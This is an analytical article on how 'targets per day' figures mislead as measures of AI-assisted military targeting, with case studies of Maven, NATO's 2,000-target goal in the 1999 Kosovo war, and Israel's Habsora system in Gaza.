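# Targets per day as a measure of performance in AI-assisted military targeting

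## What a targets-per-day figure counts

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it, and checking what the attack did. Intelligence analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders each handle part of it. Over the past decade, several armed forces have brought artificial intelligence into this work, mostly as decision-support systems, which gather data and propose targets or options but leave the formal decision to people. The US military uses Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. Journalists have described two Israeli systems, Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender.

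People often describe what AI targeting systems add by giving a rate, such as 100 targets a day, 1,000 decisions an hour, or 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours. These figures are mostly not comparable. A target, in the military sense, is a person, object or place that a force has listed for possible attack, and listing does not mean that anyone has approved an attack. Many people handle a target between the first sighting and the damage report, and a force can count it at any stage.

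### The path of one target

The fullest public account of the American targeting process is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Joint Chiefs have since replaced that edition, but only holders of a military access card can read current publications online, according to a doctrine chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025), and outside analysts still work from the 2018 text. That text describes a six-phase cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the damage. Staffs may run several phases at once.

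Suppose an army wants to stop rocket fire on a city, and one of its drones films lorries coming and going at a warehouse.

Sensors collect far more than people can watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. So computer-vision models search the footage and mark objects that look like vehicles or launchers, and an analyst accepts or rejects each mark. The Joint Chiefs call a detection that deserves a closer look an "emerging target". It may need quick action, be able to wait for ordinary planning, or match something already on a list. It may also turn out to be nothing, or to be a protected place such as a school, which belongs on the no-strike list. If the staff can't tell yet, they keep looking.

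The next step is identification, for which analysts need a precise location and enough observed detail to confirm what the object is. Software helps by putting drone video on one map with radar, intercepted signals and older reports. Whether a lorry carries rockets or food is still an inference, and a person is responsible for it.

If the warehouse still looks promising, analysts open an electronic folder on it. They record what the site does for the enemy, which other sites it works with, how fast the enemy could repair or replace it, and which part a weapon would have to hit. Once the folder meets an intermediate standard, the warehouse goes on the candidate list. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that staffs preparing air strikes have lately done most of the coordination in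 Excel and PowerPoint, with different commands holding different versions. It argues that a shared data system would remove version errors that can lead to civilian harm or strikes on friendly troops.

Validation is the check that a candidate fits the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A board or similar body does this. Before it, the commander may ask the intelligence agencies for a second opinion, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call vetting. They make vetting optional and advise against requiring it for every target, since that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. (So even on paper, and before any AI, scrutiny was something the process had to ration.)

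Planners then work out which weapon to use and how many they need, and they estimate the harm to civilians, which depends partly on the size of the weapon. The estimate informs the commander's judgment of proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The Joint Chiefs specify that the decision whether to authorise a strike that could harm civilians may not rest on a numerical process alone. Cases above a set level of expected harm go to the defense secretary or the president. Maven can rank the aircraft and other assets within reach by time, distance and fuel. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software can assemble the facts about weapons, crews and refuelling for planning air strikes but cannot replace the planners' judgment.

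The commander receives a prioritised list and approves, rejects or changes it. The draft list often has more targets than the force can reach in the period, so the staff draw a "cut line" where they expect resources to run out. The warehouse may fall below that line even if it is a lawful, useful and fully documented target.

If the warehouse is above the line, planners write it into the day's tasking order, a long, rigidly formatted document that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider well suited to automatic drafting. Planners and crews check that the target still matters and is still there. After the strike, analysts confirm the hit and estimate the physical damage, then assess whether the warehouse can still be used as one, and finally whether the strike has hurt the enemy's rocket supply as a whole. Software can also speed up the sorting of images and mission reports at this stage.

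Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI reduced hours or days of work to seconds. His assurance covers the final approval, but not how closely anyone examined the material that reached the person giving it.

### Four numbers from one day

Another invented example covers a whole day of such work. Sensors and software produce 1,000 detections. Analysts turn 200 of them into candidates with files. Of these, 120 pass validation and receive approval, and the force strikes 60.

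| Where the force counts | Number | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 1,000 | More sensors, or a lower bar for what the software marks |
| Candidates | 200 | More analysts, faster drafting, or thinner files |
| Approved targets | 120 | Better candidates, more reviewers, or looser criteria |
| Strikes | 60 | More aircraft, crews and ammunition |

A spokesman could truthfully report any of the four figures as "targets per day", though the largest is nearly seventeen times the smallest. An increase at one stage does not necessarily produce an increase at the next. Suppose new software doubles detections to 2,000 a day and the same share passes each check as before. The force now has 400 candidates and 240 approved targets a day, but if it has no more aircraft than before, it still strikes 60. "AI has doubled our targets" would be true, even though the number of strikes had not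 changed.

Even within one row, what counts as one target can vary. An airfield can be listed as a single target, or its runway, fuel store and radar can be listed separately, each with its own file. One target may have several aimpoints, and a target that survives may need a second strike, so the number of strikes and the number of targets struck can differ widely. A daily total also gives every entry the same weight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold that a target's real importance lies in its relationship to other targets in the same system, and they caution that removing one seemingly isolated entry can make a whole list ineffective. A planner following this doctrine would not treat the entries as interchangeable.

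The invented day is also simplified, because most of its 60 strikes would not be on targets detected that morning. Planned American air strikes run on a 72-hour cycle, with a new order for each 24-hour period, so today's strikes come largely from guidance about three days old. Dividing one day's strikes by the same day's detections therefore compares two different sets of targets.

A targets-per-day figure can be a goal ("We will approve 120 targets a day"), a claimed capacity ("Our system can produce 120 a day") or a result ("We approved 120 yesterday"). A claimed capacity may rest on a demonstration, an exercise or a salesperson's calculation. The opening sentence of the CSIS explainer reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before Maven. The number of targets struck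 is a result, but the tenfold increase compares capacities and implies an earlier ceiling of around 100 a day, which the explainer neither states nor sources.

### Stock, flow and delay

A force keeps prepared targets in reserve. This reserve is its target bank, a stock. Throughput, the number of targets that pass a given stage per hour, day or year, is a flow. The two obey the arithmetic of a bathtub:

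change in the bank per day = newly approved targets − targets struck − targets that lapse

Targets lapse when launchers drive away, intelligence goes stale or the plan changes. Some come back, because the enemy repairs them.

On the invented day the bank grows by 60, less whatever lapses, so the headquarters would have little reason to ask for more targets. In a bigger war, with more aircraft, the same force might start with 1,200 targets in the bank, strike 300 a day and still approve only 120 new ones. The bank would then shrink by 180 a day and be empty before the end of the first week, even if nothing lapsed. From then on the force could strike at most 120 new targets a day, however many aircraft it had. To keep up its pace, it would have to approve two and a half times as many targets a day. Otherwise it could slow down, hit old targets again, or accept candidates it would have rejected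 on the first day.

A commander who believes that steady pressure will end a war sooner has good reason to want new targets produced faster, so that the target bank doesn't run out. A high figure on a war's opening day, however, can reflect targets already in the bank more than newly produced ones. American regional commands maintain target databases for their war plans in peacetime, and a first wave of strikes can draw on years of that work.

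Finding targets is not always the bottleneck, either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that if Maven speeds up the Army's artillery, the guns will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up as well. They also recall the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when one of them watched its commander, General Tommy Franks, grow repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that had just become priorities. The planners already had those targets on file, and Franks was frustrated by the delay rather than by a shortage of targets.

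The time each target takes to process can change without changing how many are finished per day. If 200 targets a day enter a process that takes three days, about 600 are in it at any moment. If the process is shortened to one day, about 200 are in it, but 200 a day still come out. So an officer who says software made targeting "faster" may mean that each target takes less time, that more targets get through each day, or that fewer people do the same work.

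### Work done and results obtained

Military staffs use "measure of performance" for how much of a task was done, such as the number of targets struck, and "measure of effectiveness" for whether the task brought about the intended result. For the invented army, one destroyed warehouse is performance, and fewer rockets landing on the city is effectiveness. The warehouse counts the same toward performance even if the enemy emptied it the night before.

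All four of the day's numbers, including strikes, measure performance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want staffs to choose measures of both performance and effectiveness when they set the objectives, and they tell planners to concentrate on effects "rather than simply servicing a list of targets". They also concede that a mission can hit the right target at the right time and still not achieve the objective. Counts probably get the attention largely because they are ready for the evening briefing, while effects may take weeks or months to appear.

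The publication includes an example from Afghanistan. In September 2003 an American gunship attacked a group near a remote village in the Sami Ghar mountains, and the damage assessment listed eight enemy dead. The case for calling the operation effective rested instead on intelligence that fighters in the area had orders to split into teams of two to five to avoid presenting a large target. The task force took this as a sign that it was denying them sanctuary. That may be right, but small teams are also harder to find, and a sceptic could read the same report as evidence that the Taliban had adapted successfully. Measures of effectiveness are the ones that matter, but they are often this open to dispute, which is another reason a headquarters might fall back on counting.

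### When the count becomes the goal

Two observations from outside the military bear on what happens when a figure like targets per day becomes a goal. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about attempts to steer the economy through the money supply, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. A year later the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to measure. One of his examples was police clear-up rates, which a force can improve by not recording complaints. People now usually shorten both observations to the claim that a measure used as a goal tends to lose its value as a measure.

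The two mechanisms differ in that Goodhart's requires no dishonesty. Suppose analysts have been approving 120 targets a day, starting with the most important sites, and the strikes have hurt the enemy. Their commander now asks for 240. The analysts find the extra targets honestly, but these sites matter less, so the earlier relation between targets approved and harm to the enemy no longer holds. In Campbell's mechanism, an analyst under pressure to reach a number inflates the count or checks less carefully. The analyst might enter one compound as four buildings, put a new date on an old file, or stop asking awkward questions about the evidence.

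Neither man claimed that this always happens, so it has to be shown in each case. A rising count is weak evidence, since better sensors, better software or a bigger war would also raise it. A change that begins soon after someone sets a goal, and appears mainly at the stage where targets are counted, would be stronger evidence. Daily totals might bunch just above the required figure, entries might get smaller, or time per candidate might fall. A validation board that sits for ten hours has three minutes for each of 200 candidates and 90 seconds for each of 400, unless it gains members or receives better files. The best test would be an audit comparing error rates before and after the goal, with a second team reviewing the approvals without knowing their dates. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. That could well be right, and such an audit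 could support it, but the CSIS explainer gives figures on speed and staffing and none on errors.

A source may show that an official reported a rate, that a commander ordered people to reach it, or that superiors judged officers or units by whether they did. Accounts of AI targeting often conflate these claims, but each needs its own evidence. A press statement or an interview is enough to show that a rate was reported. Showing that it was a goal takes an order, a plan, or testimony about who asked for the number and when. Showing that people answered for it takes evidence such as promotion criteria, a ranking of units, or witnesses who describe a reprimand for falling short. Goodhart's mechanism can start as soon as there is a goal, while Campbell's depends mostly on the reprimand. Pressure can also be informal, as when a general praises a figure at a briefing and his staff take it as a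 goal. This leaves almost no written record, so the evidence has to come from people who were in the room.

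## NATO's goal of 2,000 targets in the Kosovo war, 1999

Commanders set target counts as goals before AI was involved. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999, after the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, refused to restore autonomy to Kosovo, a province where about nine people in ten were ethnic Albanians. The bombing lasted 78 days. Some time after the first week, General Wesley Clark of the US Army, who ran the campaign as NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told his staff to find 2,000 targets.

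*NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001), a RAND study written for the US Air Force, describes that goal. The sponsor matters because Clark disagreed with his air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, for much of the war, and Lambeth leans towards the airmen.

### A list for three nights

NATO's leaders expected Milosevic to give in within days. Short's planners had found between 250 and 300 sound military targets, but Short recalled hearing that he could bomb for two or three nights at most and so would get only 90. Of those, 51 were air defences, chosen to protect NATO's aircraft. NATO struck 40 targets on the first night.

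Milosevic did not give in, and his forces drove Kosovo's Albanians from their homes faster than before. At the end of the first week Clark had about 100 approved targets. By the end of the first month, as many as 80 percent of strikes were repeat attacks on fixed targets. Some of these made sense, since a large site has many aimpoints and the Serbs got some air-defence installations working again in under a day. But Lambeth reports that aircrews complained of risking their lives "to turn bricks into powder".

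Meanwhile, NATO's force was growing from the 430 aircraft it had at the start. Clark's request at the end of the third week would have brought the total to nearly 1,000. But NATO was striking targets faster than it was adding new ones, so the extra aircraft would have had few new targets to strike.

### From 5,000 to 2,000

Clark first obtained blanket permission from the North Atlantic Council, where the member states' ambassadors sit, to attack whole classes of target, including air defences, command posts, troops in the field and their supplies. The United States, Britain and France kept reviewing politically sensitive targets. He then asked his staff for 5,000 candidates. His planners persuaded him that Serbia did not contain 5,000 legitimate aimpoints, and he settled on 2,000 candidate targets. Some of the planners called this "T2K", presumably after Y2K, the computer bug that people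 were worried about that year.

The switch between aimpoints and targets greatly changes how close NATO was to Clark's goal of 2,000. At the Pentagon's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, an official said NATO had struck about 270 targets so far, in more than 4,000 strike sorties. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, speaking while the bombing was still going on, instead counted 1,900 aimpoints and 9,000 bombs and missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit*. Clark's goal was more than seven times the number of targets NATO had struck in nearly seven weeks, but only slightly more than the number of aimpoints.

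The figure of 2,000 was almost certainly a goal and not just a description. Clark defended it in his memoirs, and one participant remembered him pressing officers for it. When they said "Give us the targets and we will take them out", Clark would answer, "You don't get it. You develop the targets." Nothing in Lambeth's account suggests that anyone's career suffered for falling short.

Lambeth holds that the goal of 2,000 targets soon led NATO to attack things with no connection to Yugoslavia's military capability. He cites the military analyst William Arkin, who saw target selection as a mechanical process with little real military justification. Sometimes planners chose an aimpoint mainly because it was a safe distance from people's homes. One officer who arrived at the air operations centre midway through the war recalled being told on arrival that there was no plan. Another said that planners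 had chosen targets simply because somebody had approved them. NATO hit refineries, factories and bridges one or two at a time, so the Yugoslavs never had to cope with losing a whole system at once.

These are serious complaints, but not all of them count against the goal of 2,000 targets. NATO had no coherent plan before Clark set the goal, and it would probably have gone on without one if he had asked for 200. Lambeth also doesn't compare targets nominated before the goal with those nominated after it, which would settle the matter. The goal probably still made things worse, because analysts had to fill a long list and knew that politicians would balk at anything near a block of flats. Under those conditions, even honest and careful people will fill the list with targets that are easy to approve, such as isolated sheds, whether or not losing them would trouble Milosevic.

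### The case for a long list

Clark defended the goal of 2,000 as a round number "large enough to get us past the daily struggle" over how many targets he could have that day. The argument has some merit. NATO's ambassadors had once argued for more than eight hours over whether to expand the list. On the sixth day of the war, the alliance's political leaders turned down his request to hit the defence and interior ministries in Belgrade. The Dutch government refused to let NATO bomb Milosevic's palace because it contained a Rembrandt. A commander with 2,000 targets can accept a refusal more easily than one with 100, and can choose the targets that put the fewest civilians at risk from a longer list.

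Targets on the long list were also only candidates for strikes, and the hardest cases still received scrutiny. Priest (1999), in *Bombing by Committee*, part of a Washington Post series, describes the document that NATO planners sent to Bill Clinton, Tony Blair and Jacques Chirac before the attack on the Socialist Party's headquarters in Belgrade. The planners estimated that the attack might kill 50 to 100 government and party employees and 250 civilians in nearby flats. The French held out for days before they agreed. Yugoslav reports put the combined deaths from that attack and another on the state broadcaster two days later at ten. The three governments had an estimate of the harm when they made the decision, and nobody rushed it to reach a total number of targets.

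The weakness in Clark's case is that his planners had never been short of candidate targets. They had at least 250 when they received permission for 90. Most of the early shortage was in approvals, and more candidates could relieve it only if politicians would approve them.

### The Chinese embassy

American B-2 bombers struck China's embassy in Belgrade on the night of 7 May, killing three Chinese people and wounding over twenty other people. The Americans had meant to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to a House of Representatives committee that July in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

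The CIA had nominated the target itself, and Tenet told the committee that it was the agency's only nomination of the war (Zakaria, 1999, *CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit*, Reuters). American intelligence officers began considering the directorate in March and worked up the file in mid-April. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a bomber crew needs coordinates. An officer could not find the directorate on maps from 1989, 1996 and 1997, so he or she estimated its position with a land navigation method that the US military teaches for working out roughly where a distant point lies. The method is too imprecise for aiming bombs, and it led the officer to the wrong building.

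The next step was to check whether anything off limits, such as an embassy, a hospital or a school, stood nearby. The check found nothing because every database that listed the Chinese embassy still gave its old address, some four miles away. The embassy had moved in 1996, and American officials had visited the new building. A 1997 intelligence report contained the right address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Satellite pictures showed no flags or seals. Tenet said the records were out of date because the databases existed to catalogue targets, not "non-targets", and because his agencies had neglected their upkeep for years to support current operations.

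The CIA then considered the nomination at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file carried no warning that the location was an estimate, so reviewers at the US military's European headquarters and on the Joint Staff in Washington assumed that it was accurate. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had entered in the database. Tenet called this circular. The comparison could catch a typing error, but it could not reveal that the building was actually the embassy, and running it with faster software would not have changed that.

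One intelligence officer with no formal part in the matter did have doubts. He heard of the nomination by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away from the nominated building. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so. He found supporting information that evening but left for a training course without passing it on, unaware that the building was already on the target list. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that NATO would bomb it that night. He called Naples again and reached a different officer, with the aircraft already on its way. People in Naples understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

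The CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999) records that the agency's Balkan Task Force followed the electronic discussion of the target but took no part in it, and that its analysts did not know enough about the site to correct the mistake. In April 2000 the agency dismissed one mid-level employee and disciplined six others, according to the Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000).

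European newspapers quoted NATO military sources who alleged that the Americans had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying Yugoslav army radio signals. Tenet flatly denied this, and a New York Times investigation found no evidence of a deliberate act, though In These Times (2000) thought the paper's own reporting left room for doubt.

### Did the demand for targets cause it?

Tenet did not mention Clark's goal, and he told the committee that he would not use time pressure as an excuse. The clearest link comes from the Los Angeles Times (2000), which reported that the CIA had received a special request to help meet "the constant demand for new bombing targets". Priest wrote more vaguely that someone had asked the agency to help. Neither account ties the nomination to the figure of 2,000. The dates also do little to establish a link, because officers were already looking at the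 directorate in March, before Clark had asked for 5,000 targets or 2,000.

If the Los Angeles Times is right, the demand for targets brought in an agency that had no procedures for preparing them. Demand could plausibly produce errors in this way without anyone being knowingly careless. But the bad map work and old databases would have been just as dangerous in a week when only one target was nominated.

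Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told the same hearing that the embassy was the only one of about 900 targets struck in the war that planners had misidentified during target development, Zakaria reported. That total is hard to reconcile with the 270 given on 10 May unless the pace rose steeply or the counting method changed. One error in 900 would be a remarkably low rate for any process, with or without a quota. But a correctly identified building that had no military value would not count as an error, and neither would a refugee convoy that a pilot mistook for troops. Lambeth estimates that stray attacks killed no more than 500 civilians. Priest gives a range of 500 to 1,000, which includes people killed by bombs that hit their intended targets.

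### How the war ended

Milosevic capitulated in early June. Serb forces left Kosovo, and a NATO-led force of about 50,000 moved in. No NATO ground troops had fought.

Whether the bombing worked depends partly on which aim it is judged by. It failed in its original aim of stopping the violence against Kosovo's Albanians, since Milosevic's forces had almost finished driving them out before he gave in. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, found that the air attacks had little effect on Serb troops in the field and only a marginal effect on that violence. Lambeth largely agrees about the troops. By the third week, however, NATO had changed its aim to getting Serb forces out and the refugees home, and it achieved this.

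Writers disagree about why Milosevic gave in. Some credited his fear of a ground invasion, which NATO had begun to consider seriously by the end of May. Lambeth doubts this was the main reason, because an invasion would have taken months to prepare, while bombs were already falling every day. He thinks the bombing mattered most, but he also lists the loss of Russian support, a war crimes indictment, and pressure from his rich allies whose factories NATO was destroying. Short, who had wanted to concentrate on Belgrade from the start, called the result "victory by happenstance more than victory by design" in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*.

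Historians have little evidence beyond the timing to explain why Milosevic conceded, and theorists of coercion disagree about how bombing changes a leader's mind. Most of the pressures on him grew in the same few weeks, as did the number of targets struck, so historians cannot use that number to determine which pressure moved him.

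## Israel's Habsora system and the claim of 100 targets a day

Israel's air force kept running out of prepared targets in Gaza before the fighting ended, whereas NATO's planners in 1999 had more candidate targets than their governments would approve. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) set up an intelligence unit, the Targeting Directorate, to fix the shortage, and gave it AI software that included Habsora. In 2023 Lieutenant General Aviv Kochavi, who had just retired as chief of staff, said that the directorate had produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza, where the army had once produced 50 a year.

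### Why the army wanted more targets

Israel fought four large air campaigns in Gaza between 2008 and 2021. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, reports that the army struck 3,400 targets in 22 days in 2008, about 1,500 in eight days in 2012, between 5,266 and 6,231 in 51 days in 2014, and 1,500 in 11 days in 2021. These totals work out to between 100 and 190 targets a day. Intelligence officers told the magazine that at this pace the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021.

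The Jerusalem Post's *A new kind of ‘bank’* (2023), written after a visit to the directorate's secret headquarters, explains how this happened. The army built its target bank in peacetime and hit the best targets in the first days of a war. Meanwhile, Hamas and Islamic Jihad moved people and weapons out of the places the army knew about. Squads revealed their positions when they came out to fire rockets, but finding a commander's new hiding place took fresh intelligence, which the army couldn't gather fast enough.

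*Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, dates the directorate to 2019, while Kochavi dates it to 2020. The directorate brought some 200 targeting specialists together in one place. They had previously worked in scattered units that were sometimes reluctant to share what they knew, and they sometimes passed targets to the air force over a red telephone, to be written down by hand. In the Jerusalem Post's view, the software would have achieved much less without this reorganisation. Some of the gain credited to AI therefore probably came from bringing the analysts together.

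At least one senior officer was already thinking in terms of targets per day. Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed Habsora, in February 2021. During an earlier sabbatical in Washington, he had written a book about humans and machines working together, published under a pen name. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes a passage in which he asks readers to imagine 80,000 targets ready before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it. That imagined daily rate is fifteen times the 100 a day that Kochavi later boasted of.

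### What Habsora takes in and puts out

The most detailed account of Habsora is *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), which The Washington Post published that December. It draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous.

Unit 8200 stores intercepted calls and messages, satellite images, social media posts and sensor readings in a database that soldiers call "the pool". Hundreds of algorithms make predictions from this material, and Habsora collects their estimates so that an analyst can query them. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. The system produces coordinates for a tunnel, rocket launcher or other site.

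Sources disagree about whether Habsora recommends only structures or also people. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it as a system for buildings and other structures, and says a separate system, Lavender, rates people. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who worked for the Israeli government on targeting in earlier operations, told the American broadcaster NPR that Habsora could also recommend individual fighters (Brumfiel, 2023). +972 Magazine's sources said it recommended the homes of suspected militants. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a home is a building that the army lists because of who lives there.

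An analyst then reviews the recommendation. People who spoke to The Washington Post said that before the 2023 war, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the bank. An Israeli intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The army says it wants a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and the analyst's own, but RUSI points out that the army hasn't said what happens when the two disagree.

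RUSI doubts that Habsora generates targets in the full sense. To do so, it would have to weigh the reliability of many kinds of evidence and build a usable file from them, which would put it far ahead of any other military's system. RUSI thinks it more likely that the software points to patterns that deserve a closer look and people build the target. If so, a large staff using Habsora produced the 100 targets attributed to the system.

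The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes US-Israeli military cooperation, studied the system's use in 2021. It found that the army had trained the early version on plenty of examples of targets, but not on things that analysts had looked at and rejected, because nobody had kept those. A model trained this way would probably suggest too many targets, so people would have to reject more of them. Blaise Misztal, the institute's vice president, told Brumfiel he hoped the army had since corrected the problem.

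### Fifty a year against 100 a day

Kochavi gave his figures in an interview with Ynet, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, which The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023. He said the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year. In the war of May 2021, he said, the directorate's "machine" produced 100 new targets every day once it was running, and the army attacked half of them.

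Mimran's estimate, which he gave NPR that December, is more modest. A group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, he said, while he thought Habsora and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. The ratios are:

Kochavi: 100 ÷ (50 ÷ 365) = 730

Mimran, lowest: (200 ÷ 12) ÷ (100 ÷ 300) = 50

Mimran, highest: (200 ÷ 10) ÷ (50 ÷ 300) = 120

Kochavi had told a military conference in late 2022 that the army now produced a year's worth of targets "in a month or two, depending on the arena", according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022). The officers who briefed The Jerusalem Post gave a figure for targets that the unit had both found and approved.

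| Who made the claim | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, late 2022 | One year's targets | The same number in one or two months | 6- to 12-fold |
| Officers who briefed The Jerusalem Post, 2023 | 10 targets in 10 days | About 100 in 10 days | 10-fold |
| Kochavi, June 2023 | 50 a year in Gaza | 100 a day in May 2021 | 730-fold |
| Mimran, December 2023 | 50 to 100 in 300 days, by 20 officers | About 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50- to 120-fold |

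Kochavi's two claims about the same unit differ by a factor of at least 60, and the newspaper's figures may explain why. The earlier rate of ten targets in ten days comes to 365 a year, about seven times Kochavi's 50, presumably because the unit worked on Lebanon and other fronts as well as Gaza. After 2019 the unit approved about ten targets a day in ordinary times, a tenth of Kochavi's wartime rate. His 730-fold increase therefore combines a factor of about 7 from comparing Gaza with all fronts, a factor of 10 from comparing peace with war, and a factor of 10 from the improvement itself. These numbers are round, and the split depends on what the newspaper's count covers. But a tenfold improvement agrees with what Kochavi said in 2022, and it is probably a better estimate of the combined effect of AI and reorganisation than a 730-fold one.

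The jump in targets from peace to war can be explained without software. Analysts have far more to find when launchers are firing, squads are moving and commanders are making calls than they do in a quiet month.

Mimran's starting rate is close to Kochavi's, since 50 to 100 targets in 300 days is about 60 to 120 a year. Nearly all the difference is in the later rate, which Mimran puts at 17 to 20 a day and Kochavi at 100. Mimran was also counting the targets the software can suggest, before anyone reviews them. If analysts rejected about half of those suggestions, his estimate would be close to the ten approved targets a day that officers described to the newspaper. He also didn't say how many people work alongside the software, so his ratio doesn't measure output per analyst.

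Kochavi's figure of 50 also can't count the same thing as the army's totals of targets struck. Less than two years passed between the wars of 2012 and 2014. At 50 a year, the army would have prepared fewer than 100 new targets in that time, yet in 2014 it struck more than 5,000. The 50 were probably carefully researched sites, and most of the 5,000 were older entries, repeat attacks and things that troops and pilots found once the shooting had started. (The translation in +972 Magazine has Kochavi saying that "there were times" when the army made 50 a year, which would make it a low point and not an average.)

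The kind of target also changed. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of a junior Hamas member whom a small piece of intelligence places near a small green and orange wall. Nobody would have spent time on him before 2019, but afterwards the directorate had the capacity to look for him. He counts as one target, just as the head of Hamas's cyber command does. Adding people like him to the count reflects a real gain in what the army can find, but it lowers the average value of a target.

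### What 100 a day did in May 2021

Near the end of the 11-day war, Zitun's *IDF: Most main targets in Gaza have been hit* quoted Military Intelligence officials as saying that the army had almost used up its target bank in Gaza. Kochavi says the directorate was producing 100 targets a day during that war.

Both statements can be true, because the army struck about 136 targets a day. With 100 coming in, the bank would have shrunk by 36 a day, plus any targets that lapsed. But Kochavi also said that the army attacked only half the new targets. Over 11 days that would have left about 550 untouched, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly empty bank. Perhaps the officials were counting only the important sites they had prepared before the war. Otherwise, most of the unattacked targets must have lapsed or been judged not worth attacking, and the useful rate was nearer 50 a day than 100.

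Other counts from the same war are lower still. The Washington Post cites a talk by a Unit 8200 commander who said the army had used data science to hit 450 targets. Brumfiel, drawing on press reports, gives about 200 for Habsora. Israel struck 1,500 targets in total, so these counts amount to 30 percent and 13 percent. People using older methods or other tools still found most of the targets, even though Israeli commanders called it the first AI war.

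The officers Zitun interviewed were delighted, and spoke of carrying out in days the plans they had worked on for years. In late 2022 Kochavi told the conference that Hamas was "not even thinking of responding" to Israeli attacks. Less than a year later, Hamas led the deadliest attack in Israel's history. Its fighters then used tunnels that the army believed it had destroyed in 2021, but which Hamas had repaired.

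### The war that began in October 2023

The army published running totals from the start of the new war. The first figure below comes from a spokesperson's statement that +972 Magazine reported. The November totals come from an IDF bulletin, *Daily Recap* and *Operational Update* (all 2023), and the last figure comes from Brumfiel.

| Date | Targets struck in Gaza | Average per day since 7 October |
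|---|---|---|
| 11 October | 2,687 | About 540 |
| 1 November | Over 11,000 | About 420 |
| 8 November | Over 14,000 | About 420 |
| 10 November | Over 15,000 | About 430 |
| 14 December | Over 22,000 | About 320, including a week's truce |

The pace in the first five weeks was about three times that of 2021. By mid-December the Gaza health ministry had counted more than 18,000 dead, and an independent analysis had found damage to about one building in three. The army disputes the ministry's data, which doesn't separate civilians from fighters.

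In early November the army began to promote the directorate. It said Military Intelligence was using AI and automated tools to "produce reliable targets quickly and accurately", according to The Times of Israel's *IDF says it’s using AI*. In a press release on 2 November, with dramatic music and footage of exploding buildings, the army said Habsora had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, The Washington Post reports.

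The word "helped" is broad here. Ynet's *Seek and destroy*, an admiring article from the same days, reported that the directorate had entered the war with several thousand targets in Gaza, had since tripled its list, and was producing about 150 a day. At that rate it would have added about 4,000 targets in the war's first 27 days. If those 4,000 tripled the list, it grew from about 2,000 to 6,000, only half of the 12,000 targets the army said it had struck. If the list began at 4,000, tripling it would have taken about 300 new targets a day, twice the reported rate. The army must have been counting different things, and thousands of the 12,000 were probably repeat attacks, several aimpoints at one site, or targets called in by ground troops.

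The figures do support a Washington Post report, based on two unnamed people familiar with the operation, that the target bank ran low after the first bombardment and that Habsora refilled it quickly enough for the campaign to continue without a break. With about 440 targets struck and 150 added each day, a bank of 4,000 would last two weeks. Before the war, a senior officer had told The Jerusalem Post that the army could for the first time produce targets faster than it attacked them, according to +972 Magazine. That would have been barely true at the pace of 2021, but it was far from true at the pace of October 2023.

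So the rate at which the army could produce targets limited this campaign, as it had not limited NATO's. Without Habsora, the army probably could not have kept up its pace. People who think the bombing was necessary will consider this resupply of targets the system's great success, but it is also the main argument against the system.

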